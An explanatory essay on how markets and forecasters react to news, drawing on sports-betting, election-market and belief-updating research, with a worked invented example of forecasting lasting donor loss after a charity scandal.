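Three political shocks are too few to show how traders usually react. Football provides thousands of sudden events with exact times and clear outcomes. Choi and Hui (2012), in *The Role of Surprise*, studied the first goal in 2,017 matches on Betfair. They measured surprise as the other team's chance of winning just before the goal minus the scoring team's chance. If a team with a 15% chance scored against one with a 65% chance, the surprise was 50 percentage points.

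Traders generally underreacted. Two minutes after an expected or mildly surprising goal, the scoring team's price was too low. When the surprise exceeded roughly 40 to 55 points, depending on the statistical model, the price was too high. The errors shrank by about 40% a minute and had mostly disappeared after five minutes. The evidence for overreaction is weaker. In a simple count of matches with very surprising goals, the scoring teams won less often than their prices implied, but the difference was not statistically significant.

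Bettors have long tended to pay slightly too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, which could produce a similar pattern. An underdog that has just scored may still be unlikely to win, so its price would be too high even if bettors didn't overreact to the goal. Choi and Hui found no such bias in prices before kick-off, and the errors faded quickly, which also suggests that the goals caused them. However, Gauriot and Page found that the bias grows towards the end of a match.

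Gauriot and Page avoided this problem by studying 5,176 shots that hit a goalpost, of which 970 went in and 4,206 bounced out. Whether such a shot goes in is largely luck, so the misses show what would have happened to prices without a goal. They compared shots from almost the same spot and found that traders reacted about correctly on average. Just after a goal, the scoring team's price was 1.1 points too low, with a margin of error from 1.5 points too high to 3.1 points too low.

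The largest exception came after a goal broke a tie in the last 15 minutes, when the scoring team's price was 17 points too low. This result held up after a correction for testing 132 situations. Most of the error faded quickly, but some remained five minutes later. The published version, *How Market Prices React to Information* (Gauriot and Page, 2026), also describes the underreaction to large shocks as short-lived.

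Prices may have underreacted because traders ran out of money. A late winning goal can lift a contract from a low price to nearly the full payout. With £100, a trader can buy 1,000 contracts at 10p but only 111 at 90p, so the people who understand the news have less power to correct the price. If so, the underreaction is weak evidence of how people judge news when they are not betting.

Light trading can also make a market's first reaction to news too small or too large. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) examines live basketball contracts on Kalshi, an American exchange. Prices adjusted quickly to conspicuous events such as three-point shots when trading was heavy, but when it was light they moved too little at first and then drifted further in the same direction. On Polymarket, by contrast, a shortage of sellers seems to have made the price overshoot after the debate.

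### Weak news and strong news

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) offers an explanation for many of the conflicting results. People often know whether news is good or bad but not how much it should change their minds, so they treat it as moderately informative. This makes them overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

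In the first experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated which deck it had come from. When the decks were almost alike, people treated the card as about twice as informative as it was. When the decks were very different, they treated it as less informative than it was. In another experiment, basketball fans overreacted to baskets early in a game, when a basket has little bearing on the result, and underreacted to late ones.

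For real markets, the researchers used a test that doesn't require knowing the correct probability. As people learn about an event, their forecasts should move only as much as their uncertainty falls. For a probability p, uncertainty is p(1 − p), and on average over many cases:

sum of squared changes in p = uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end

If the left side is larger on average, forecasts are moving too much. Using only the three prices in the table above, the squared changes in Trump's price after the debate add up to 0.111² + 0.091², or 0.021. His uncertainty fell by only 0.005, from 0.238 to 0.233, so the movement was about four times what the fall in uncertainty would justify. An average gap this large over hundreds of debates would be strong evidence of overreaction, but a single case can produce one by chance.

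Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to about 260,000 sporting events and 20 years of American share options. Prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news was only weak evidence about it, and too little when the outcome was near.

Discounting all fresh news by the same amount can make some forecasts worse. Suppose the chance of lasting damage from a scandal starts at 10%. One forecaster sees weak evidence, 55 to 45 in favour of lasting damage, and treats it as twice as strong as it is. Another sees very strong evidence, 95 to 5, and treats it as half as strong as it is. If an editor then halves each forecast's move away from 10%, the first forecast ends up closer to the correct figure, but the second, which was already too low, ends up further from it.

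| Probability of lasting damage | After weak evidence | After strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 12% | 68% |
| Forecaster's estimate | 14% | 33% |
| Estimate after the editor's discount | 12% | 21% |

The discount corrects a small error in the weak case and makes a serious error worse in the strong one.

People can easily confuse vivid evidence with strong evidence when judging a scandal. The video of David Dao was vivid but weak evidence about how many people would fly with United the next year, while Wirecard's missing money was strong evidence about the company's future, even for people who found accounting dull. Share prices suggest a similar pattern. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), which covers 1.68 million news events, concludes that investors underreact to numbers and overreact to stories.

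Whether forecasters overreact to news may also depend on the question they are answering. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when they judged what was true of the present but overreacted when they predicted what would happen next. If this carries over to scandals, people could be too slow to believe that a company is badly run and too quick to predict that its customers will leave.

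Choi and Hui found overreaction to goals by underdogs, which does not fit the distinction between weak and strong evidence. Such a goal is surprising, but it is also strong evidence about the match, so Augenblick and colleagues' theory predicts underreaction.

### Election markets at close range

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges in the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. On PredictIt, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Kalshi and Polymarket had more bets on oddities, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word. After adjustment for this difference, the two did not differ significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate.

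Prices were often inconsistent even when they favored the eventual winner. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), the prices of a Harris victory and a Trump victory did not add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election. Exchanges also priced the same contracts differently. In the national presidential markets, prices that rose one day often fell soon afterwards, which Clinton and Huang attribute to overreaction or to traders taking quick profits. Heavier trading did not make markets more accurate.

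Traders in other elections seem to have made the opposite mistake. Gelman argued in 2016 that traders had once chased every new poll but had since come to trust the market price too much. In the week before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, the odds stayed near 5 to 1 against Leave while polls showed steady support for it. Gelman acknowledged that Leave's victory alone did not prove those odds wrong, since an outcome with odds of 5 to 1 against it should happen one time in six.

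*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also reports that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. A price of 80 cents would then be too low, and a price of 20 cents too high. If traders thought a resignation unlikely, its inflated price would look like exaggerated alarm, though the error has nothing to do with how recent the news is.

Most people see these prices in news reports, often just after the prices have jumped. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied jumps of at least five points that came with heavy buying or selling. In the days after such a jump, journalists quoted the market's odds about a third more often than in its ordinary weeks. The same news may have caused both the jump and the coverage. Either way, readers are more likely to see a price when traders have had little time to correct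 it. Moving a price doesn't necessarily take much money. In the typical market where the researchers could measure it, a five-point move came with about $22,000 of net buying or selling.

### Forecasts about scandals themselves

The damage from a scandal is harder to define than the result of an election or football match, where traders know the end date and exactly what counts as winning. The closest comparison would be forecasting-platform questions about whether an accused official will resign, an inquiry will open or a boycott will reduce a company's sales. Metaculus collects probability estimates on such questions, Good Judgment employs forecasters with strong records, and Manifold runs markets mainly with play money.

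*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) describes Metaculus forecasts over five years as closely aligned with outcomes. However, only about half of the observed frequencies fell within a range that should contain about 90% of them if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Forecasters could also have a good overall record and still exaggerate the consequences of scandals, because errors on a few hundred such questions could go unnoticed among thousands about economics or technology.

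To test whether markets and forecasters exaggerate the effects of scandals, a researcher would compare the probabilities they gave on the first day of each scandal with how often the predicted events happened. The sample would have to include questions that people later lost interest in.

The share of questions that end in "no change" would be misleading without their deadlines. Suppose half of all accused ministers eventually leave, at an even rate over ten months. A question about whether a minister will leave in the first month then resolves "no" 95% of the time. A forecaster who used that figure as the chance of a minister surviving the year would be badly wrong, since the actual chance is 50%.

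The choice of score can also hide overreaction. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* that averaging each day's forecast errors can reward predictable reversals if the forecast happened to move towards the eventual outcome. A forecaster who raises the chance of resignation to 80% whenever a politician is accused will score very well in the cases that end in resignation.

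AI systems have roughly caught up with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Metaculus' Ben Wilson, reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots. Tests of how AI models react to news have used weaker models and have not focused on scandals, and their results conflict. Yuan and colleagues found that small models changed their forecasts too little, while the model in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) overreacted to recent figures in a forecasting game.

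## How to forecast whether the damage will last

Few scandals have a prediction market of their own, so an organisation's managers, donors or critics usually have to make the forecast themselves. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described how people making forecasts tend to study the details of the case in front of them and give little weight to how similar cases turned out. They called this the internal approach and recommended also taking an external approach, which treats the case as one of many. Forecasters now usually call these the inside view and the outside view.

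This invented example shows how the outside view can work for a scandal. A newspaper reports that a charity running hostels for homeless people ignored two complaints that a manager was taking residents' money. The regulator opens an inquiry the same day. The charity has 40,000 regular donors, and its fundraising director thinks there is a 70% chance that many of them will leave for good. The figures for the charity and for similar past cases are also invented.

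### Write the question first

"Will the number of people giving by monthly direct debit be more than 10% below trend one year after the story?" is a better question than "Will many donors leave for good?", which has no clear answer even afterwards. Donor numbers had been growing by 2% a year, so the trend for that date is 40,800, and the answer is yes if fewer than 36,720 people are giving this way.

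This version names an outcome, an audience and a date. Without them, a director who lost 4% of his donors could say a year later that he had really been worried about trust. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of careful wording. Forecasters had to say whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. The question covered every way of leaving, so nobody could argue afterwards about whether a particular exit counted.

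A forecast should also include separate questions about other audiences. Oxfam, for example, had more to fear from the government than from its regular donors, so a charity with large public grants should ask whether it will still have them in a year.

A recession could also push donor numbers 10% below trend. The charity can allow for this by comparing its donor numbers with those of similar charities. The simpler question, without that comparison, also works if the forecaster counts past cases by the same definition.

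### Choose the past cases before reading on

Next, the forecaster should choose a reference class, a set of similar past controversies, before reading more of the coverage. Kahneman and Tversky warned that knowing a case in detail, or being deeply involved in it, makes it seem unique and makes it harder to see how other cases are relevant. A director who has read forty articles about his own charity, for example, will find some way in which each earlier scandal was different.

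The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) sorts remedies for bias into those that change the thinker, such as training, and those that change the environment. Setting a fixed order of work belongs to the second group. The director only has to make a list before he opens the newspaper, whether or not he is calm.

Choosing a reference class involves a compromise between how similar the cases are and how many there are. Kahneman and Tversky discuss a publisher who wants to predict a book's sales and could compare it with the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The author's other books are the most similar, but there are few of them, and the new one may sell better or worse than any of them. The class of hardcover novels is large but includes very different books. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best choice.

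The charity has a similar choice of comparison cases. It has had only one earlier controversy of its own, which is too few to base a forecast on. Hundreds of charities have had bad press, but many of those stories were trivial. A reasonable group in between is charities that a national newspaper accused of failing the people they serve.

The right unit of measurement can make unlike cases comparable. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the costs of two development projects may have little in common, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can be compared. For the same reason, the charity's question uses a percentage below trend rather than a number of donors or a sum of money.

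The forecaster then has to find the cases by a rule, because famous cases are easier to remember. The director can name eight charities that fit the description, and five of them ended the year more than 10% below trend, which suggests a base rate of 63%. A search of fifteen years of newspaper archives turns up another 42, five of which ended the year that far below trend. The base rate is therefore 10 in 50, or 20%. Charities that closed have to be counted among those that ended more than 10% below trend, or the sample will contain only survivors.

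McKinsey Quarterly, published by the consultancy McKinsey, describes a similar surprise among a group of people who expected an investment to return about 50%. When they filled in a table of comparable investments, they found that their estimate was more than double the return on the most similar ones. A consultancy's anecdote is weak evidence that the method makes forecasts more accurate, but it shows how far an estimate can be from past results when nobody checks them.

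Even 50 cases leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Some events have hardly any precedents, such as effective altruism's loss of its most famous donor when FTX collapsed. For such problems, Kahneman and Tversky advise moving to a more general class. To predict England's share of a future market in urban transport, they would start from its shares of the markets in other advanced technologies. Similarly, a forecaster in November 2022 could have looked at organisations of any kind that suddenly lost their main funder.

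### Adjust the base rate

A base rate leaves out the details of the case, which the forecaster can add with likelihood ratios. A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of cases with lasting damage that had the sign, divided by the share of cases without lasting damage that had it. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast probability of lasting damage, and one below 1 lowers it.

Two signs on the first day suggest that the damage will last. The regulator has opened an inquiry, which could end in an official finding, and court findings seem to hurt companies more than accusations do. The donors can also leave easily, by cancelling a direct debit, and ease of switching may have made the Bud Light boycott worse. But the story rests on a single disclosure and nothing further has come out, which suggests that the damage will fade.

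| Sign on the first day | In the 10 cases with lasting damage | In the 40 cases without | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official inquiry | 6 (60%) | 12 (30%) | 2 |
| Donors can leave easily | 9 (90%) | 24 (60%) | 1.5 |
| Single disclosure, nothing further | 4 (40%) | 32 (80%) | 0.5 |

The forecaster has to record each sign as it stood on the first day of the past case. If he counts inquiries that opened six months later, he is using information he doesn't yet have about his own charity.

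Likelihood ratios multiply odds, not probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 0.25. The calculation is:

0.25 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Here 0.375/1.375 is 27%.

The three signs nearly cancel out, so the forecast is only 7 percentage points above the base rate. The director's probability of 70% means odds of 2.33, more than nine times the base-rate odds of 0.25. That would be justified only if the first day's evidence were over nine times as common among charities that suffered lasting damage as among those that didn't.

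Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent within each group of cases, and they may well not be. For instance, a regulator may be more likely to open an inquiry when several accusations appear at once, so the first and third signs would partly measure the same thing. The forecaster could avoid this problem by looking only at past cases that shared all three signs, but there might be only two or three of those among 50 charities. With so little data, 27% is best read as "somewhat above the base rate".

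Kahneman and Tversky proposed a different correction, which makes a useful check. It applies to quantities, such as the size of the fall. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate and then moves it towards the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between such predictions and the outcomes. If nobody has kept records, the forecaster can estimate how often he would correctly pick the larger of two outcomes, then double that share and subtract 1 to get a rough value for r. In their example, books in a category sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. He thinks he could rank two manuscripts correctly 80% of the time, so r is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is 8,800.

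The fundraising director expects donor numbers to end up 24% below trend, while the average in the 50 cases was 4% below. Predicting donors' reactions is harder than judging manuscripts, and he thinks he would rank two charities correctly 60% of the time. That gives an r of 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 4 + 0.2 × (24 − 4), or 8% below trend. This is a noticeable loss but smaller than the 10% in the question, which is consistent with a probability well under half.

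Kahneman and Tversky warned that people may overestimate how predictable outcomes are, because they remember the times a strong first impression proved right. They also wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

### List what else will happen

The diary experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests also writing down what else will happen during the year. The charity's list includes a Christmas appeal, a rise in the minimum wage, probably an overseas disaster that draws donations elsewhere, and the regulator's report, due in about nine months.

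Most of these events should not change the 27%. The 50 charities in the reference class also had Christmas appeals and competed with disasters, so the base rate already includes the effects of such events. A forecaster who lowers the figure again because "people will have other things on their minds" counts them twice. The list matters more for the intuitive estimate of 24%, which the director made while thinking only about the scandal.

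Unusual events do justify changing the forecast. If the charity is about to move all its donors to a new payment system, some will drop out whatever they think of the scandal, and few charities in the class will have done the same. Kahneman and Tversky observed that experts often assume normal conditions without saying so, and that this makes them too confident. The forecaster has to check that assumption to write the list.

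The list also shows when attention is likely to return. The regulator's report will put the charity back in the news after most people have forgotten the original story.

### Set dates for updating

The charity's forecaster decides on the first day to revise the figure after one month, after three months and when the regulator reports. Without fixed dates, people tend to revise a forecast when a headline alarms them and leave it alone when nothing happens, even though a month without news is also evidence.

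After a month, a second newspaper reports a similar complaint from another hostel. Among the charity scandals that began with a single disclosure, a second disclosure followed within a month in three of the four that did lasting damage (75%) and in eight of the 32 that did not (25%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds of lasting damage from 0.375 to 1.125 and the probability from 27% to 53%.

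If the month had passed quietly, the ratio would have been 25% divided by 75%, or a third, and the forecast would have fallen to 11%. On the first day, the chance of a second disclosure within the month was about 39%. Weighting the two possible forecasts by their chances gives 0.39 × 53% + 0.61 × 11%, which equals the original 27%. A sound forecast should match the average of its possible later values, so if the director had expected the figure to fall on average over the month, he should have lowered it at once.

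Three cases out of four are far too few to establish a ratio, so a real forecaster would partly be guessing the figure of 3. Writing that guess down before the news arrives is still better than choosing a number while reading about the second hostel.

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasters who answered 481 questions about world politics, and found that the most accurate made frequent, small updates. The average forecaster made about two forecasts per question, including the first, and moved by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, an elite group, made about five and moved by 11 points.

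Copying accurate forecasters' small updates without starting from a good forecast would reduce accuracy. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts as if everyone had made updates 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Updates 20–30% larger made them about 0.3% more accurate. Accurate forecasters seem to have made small updates because their first forecasts were already good and needed less correction.

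However, the same forecasts moved too much on average, according to a version of the last section's test for excess movement. The two results are hard to combine into one rule about whether people overreact. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their findings may not hold where single events often change the odds sharply, as in sport or drug trials. A second disclosure is that kind of event, so a move of 26 points can be reasonable.

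Re-entering an old forecast unchanged was associated with slightly lower accuracy, so on each date the charity's forecaster should work through the signs again instead of just confirming the last figure.

### Score the result

A year later, somebody counts the donors and scores the forecast. The Brier score is the usual measure:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Mellers and colleagues used an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score for a question with two answers.

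| First-day forecast | Score if donors are more than 10% below trend | Score if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, the director's gut answer | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 27%, after the procedure | 0.53 | 0.07 |

If the donors do leave, the director gets the better score, but that would happen 27% of the time even if 27% was the correct probability. One outcome can't show which forecaster has better judgement. Over 20 separate scandals with the same true probability and the same two forecasts, the director's gut forecasts would have the better total only about 2% of the time.

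The forecaster should keep the first-day estimate and score it separately from later ones. Forecasting tournaments often average scores over every day a question is open, so someone who was badly wrong on the first day can raise their average by following the news.

Written scores also make it possible to learn. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave a range they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside it more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did much better. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was because forecasters faced similar situations again and again and soon found out what happened. A National Academies report on intelligence analysis in the United States likewise notes that people without orderly feedback commonly become overconfident. A charity may have one scandal in a decade, so its staff will get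 very little feedback from their own cases, but a regulator, an insurer or a public relations firm sees enough scandals to keep a useful record.

### What the training experiments found

The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and their colleagues tested some of these methods in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to use reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Another version taught them to imagine a wider range of possible futures.

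Both versions of the training improved accuracy in the first year, and the probability training helped more. The scores from the first week of each question are the closest to a day-one forecast. They use the older scale, on which always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Average Brier score in the first week | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, people working alone | 0.44 | 0.40 |
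| Year 1, people in teams | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Year 2, people working alone | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Year 2, people in teams | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by about 9% in both years. In the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week of a question, and the overall benefit of training that week was not statistically significant. Training did help later. Superforecasters, who worked in teams together, scored 0.25 in the first week, so training explains only a small part of the difference between ordinary and excellent forecasters.

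Atanasov and colleagues report that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10% over all four years. It also made updates 12% smaller on average, although it included no instruction to make small ones. The researchers suggest that people who had grounded their first forecast in a base rate changed it less in response to each piece of news.

A newer analysis is less encouraging about training. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who joined the tournament in its second, third or fourth season. The trained forecasters used more statistical reasoning and cited more facts in their written explanations, but the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a true benefit of up to about 0.2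 standard deviations.

This doesn't cancel the earlier results, because Karvetski and colleagues left out both the first season, when everyone was new and training clearly helped, and people who returned for another year. But their results show that people can learn to write like good forecasters without becoming noticeably more accurate. In the same data, human judges rated longer explanations more highly, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Trustees who receive a ten-page assessment of the scandal should therefore ask about the author's past scores.

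In the tournament's last year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts with the box for reference classes ticked were more accurate than the rest. Better forecasters may simply have ticked it more often, so this only modestly supports putting the reference class near the start.

Very short training may also reduce overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence of steps or forecasts about scandals.

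### Choosing a class to suit the answer

A trustee who wants good news could propose a different reference class, such as long-established charities that apologised within a week. If only 5% of those lost many donors, the forecast from the same three signs would be 7% instead of 27%. A critic could just as easily propose charities that concealed theft. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, calls such disputes "reference class tennis", according to LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*. Each side insists that the event obviously belongs in its own reference class, and the outside view offers no way to decide between them.

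Yudkowsky also objects that experiments supporting the outside view used cases very similar to past ones, such as Christmas shopping from one year to the next. Scandals vary more than that. As a rough check, the base rate is less reliable if the new scandal differs more from the past scandals in its reference class than they differ from each other.

The dispute matters less if somebody with no stake in the answer picks the class before anyone has calculated its base rate. When two classes seem reasonable, the forecaster can make a forecast from each and report the range. Base rates of 12% and 30%, for example, would lead to forecasts of 17% and 39%. The range is wide, but even its upper end is far below 70%.

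### Counting one sign twice

The choice of class can also cause double counting. Eighteen of the 50 charities were under official inquiry on the first day, and six of those suffered lasting damage. A forecaster who uses only these 18 has a base rate of 33%, or odds of 0.5, which already includes the effect of an inquiry. Multiplying by the other two ratios gives odds of 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, or 27%, the same as before. If he also multiplies by 2 for the inquiry, he counts it twice and gets 43%.

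The 0.5 for a single disclosure also stays in the calculation when the second disclosure adds a factor of 3. The 0.5 describes how the scandal looked on the first day, which hasn't changed, and the 3 already measures how much worse things are for a charity whose scandal began that way. Removing the 0.5 would count the second disclosure twice and give 69%, almost exactly the director's gut answer.

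Ten news articles that repeat one accusation contain one piece of evidence, but readers can easily mistake them for more. Kahneman and Tversky found that people predicted a student's class standing more confidently from a single B than from an A and a C, although two grades contain more information than one. People seem to draw confidence from consistency, and reports from the same source are bound to be consistent.

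### Discounting every scandal alike

Someone who has read that most scandals pass may start giving every scandal a low probability of lasting damage. If 20% of scandals do lasting damage, a forecaster who says 20% every time will be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts won't help anyone tell a bad week from a collapse like Wirecard's.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) splits the Brier score into calibration error and refinement, which measures how well a forecaster sorts cases into groups with different outcomes. Foster and Hart argue that only refinement is evidence of expertise, since forecasters can always make their calibration error as small as they like.

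To see what sorting adds, suppose 20 out of 100 scandals do lasting damage. A forecaster divides the 100 into two groups of 50. He gives each scandal in the first group a 36% chance of doing lasting damage, and 18 of them do. He gives each scandal in the second group a 4% chance, and two do.

| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70% for every scandal | 0.41 |
| 5% for every scandal | 0.18 |
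| 20% for every scandal | 0.16 |
| 36% for half and 4% for the other half | 0.13 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the base rate instead of expecting every scandal to do lasting damage. Treating every scandal as trivial gives a worse score than using the base rate, because the forecaster is badly wrong about the 20 that matter. The rest of the improvement comes from looking at each case.

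### Using what insiders know

The reference class is based on what outsiders could see of each charity, but the director can also read the complaints file. If it contains six more complaints from other hostels, he has little reason to rely on the 39% chance of a second disclosure, because journalists and the regulator are now looking for those complaints. If he is sure that at least one will come out within the month, his forecast should already be close to 53%, before the press reports anything new.

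Insiders can easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true accusation because they expect people to forget it. The base rate of lasting damage is low partly because it includes accusations that were exaggerated or that nobody could confirm. A director who knows that the accusation against his charity is true, and that the charity ignored it, has reason to think lasting damage is more likely than the base rate.

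### Acting on a 27% chance

A forecast of 27% means the donors will probably stay, but it can still justify spending money immediately. The 40,000 donors give £10 a month each, which is £4.8 million a year in total. If lasting damage means losing 15% of that for three years, the loss is £2.16 million.

The charity could pay £50,000 for an outside investigator and a letter to every donor explaining what the investigator will examine. If this lowers the chance of lasting damage from 27% to 22%, it saves 5% of £2.16 million on average, or £108,000, about twice its cost. A new name and a national advertising campaign would cost £700,000 but save only £583,000 on average, even if they removed the risk completely.

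The letter may achieve less if it is sent after the second disclosure, when the probability has reached 53%, because donors who have already cancelled are harder to win back than donors who are still deciding. The director was therefore right to want to act on the first day, but wrong to think the damage was more likely than not.

The figures of 27% and 22% are conditional forecasts, so the forecaster should record which course the charity chose and score only that one.

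### Keeping the wrong separate from the damage

The forecast is about how donors will react, not how badly the charity treated its residents, and the reaction can be far out of proportion to the harm. Bud Light lost more than a quarter of its sales after a sponsored post that injured nobody. A charity might seriously harm poor, unknown people and lose hardly any donors.

The two questions also need different evidence. To find out what happened in the hostels, somebody has to read the complaints, check the residents' accounts and interview the staff. Past donation figures don't help with that, and the investigation's results should not be delayed until the forecast is ready.

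It helps to give the two jobs to different people who report to the trustees separately. If one report covers both, a low probability of losing donors can look like a reason to do less for the residents. The charity has to repay the stolen money and deal with the manager whether the forecast is 70%, 27% or 1%.
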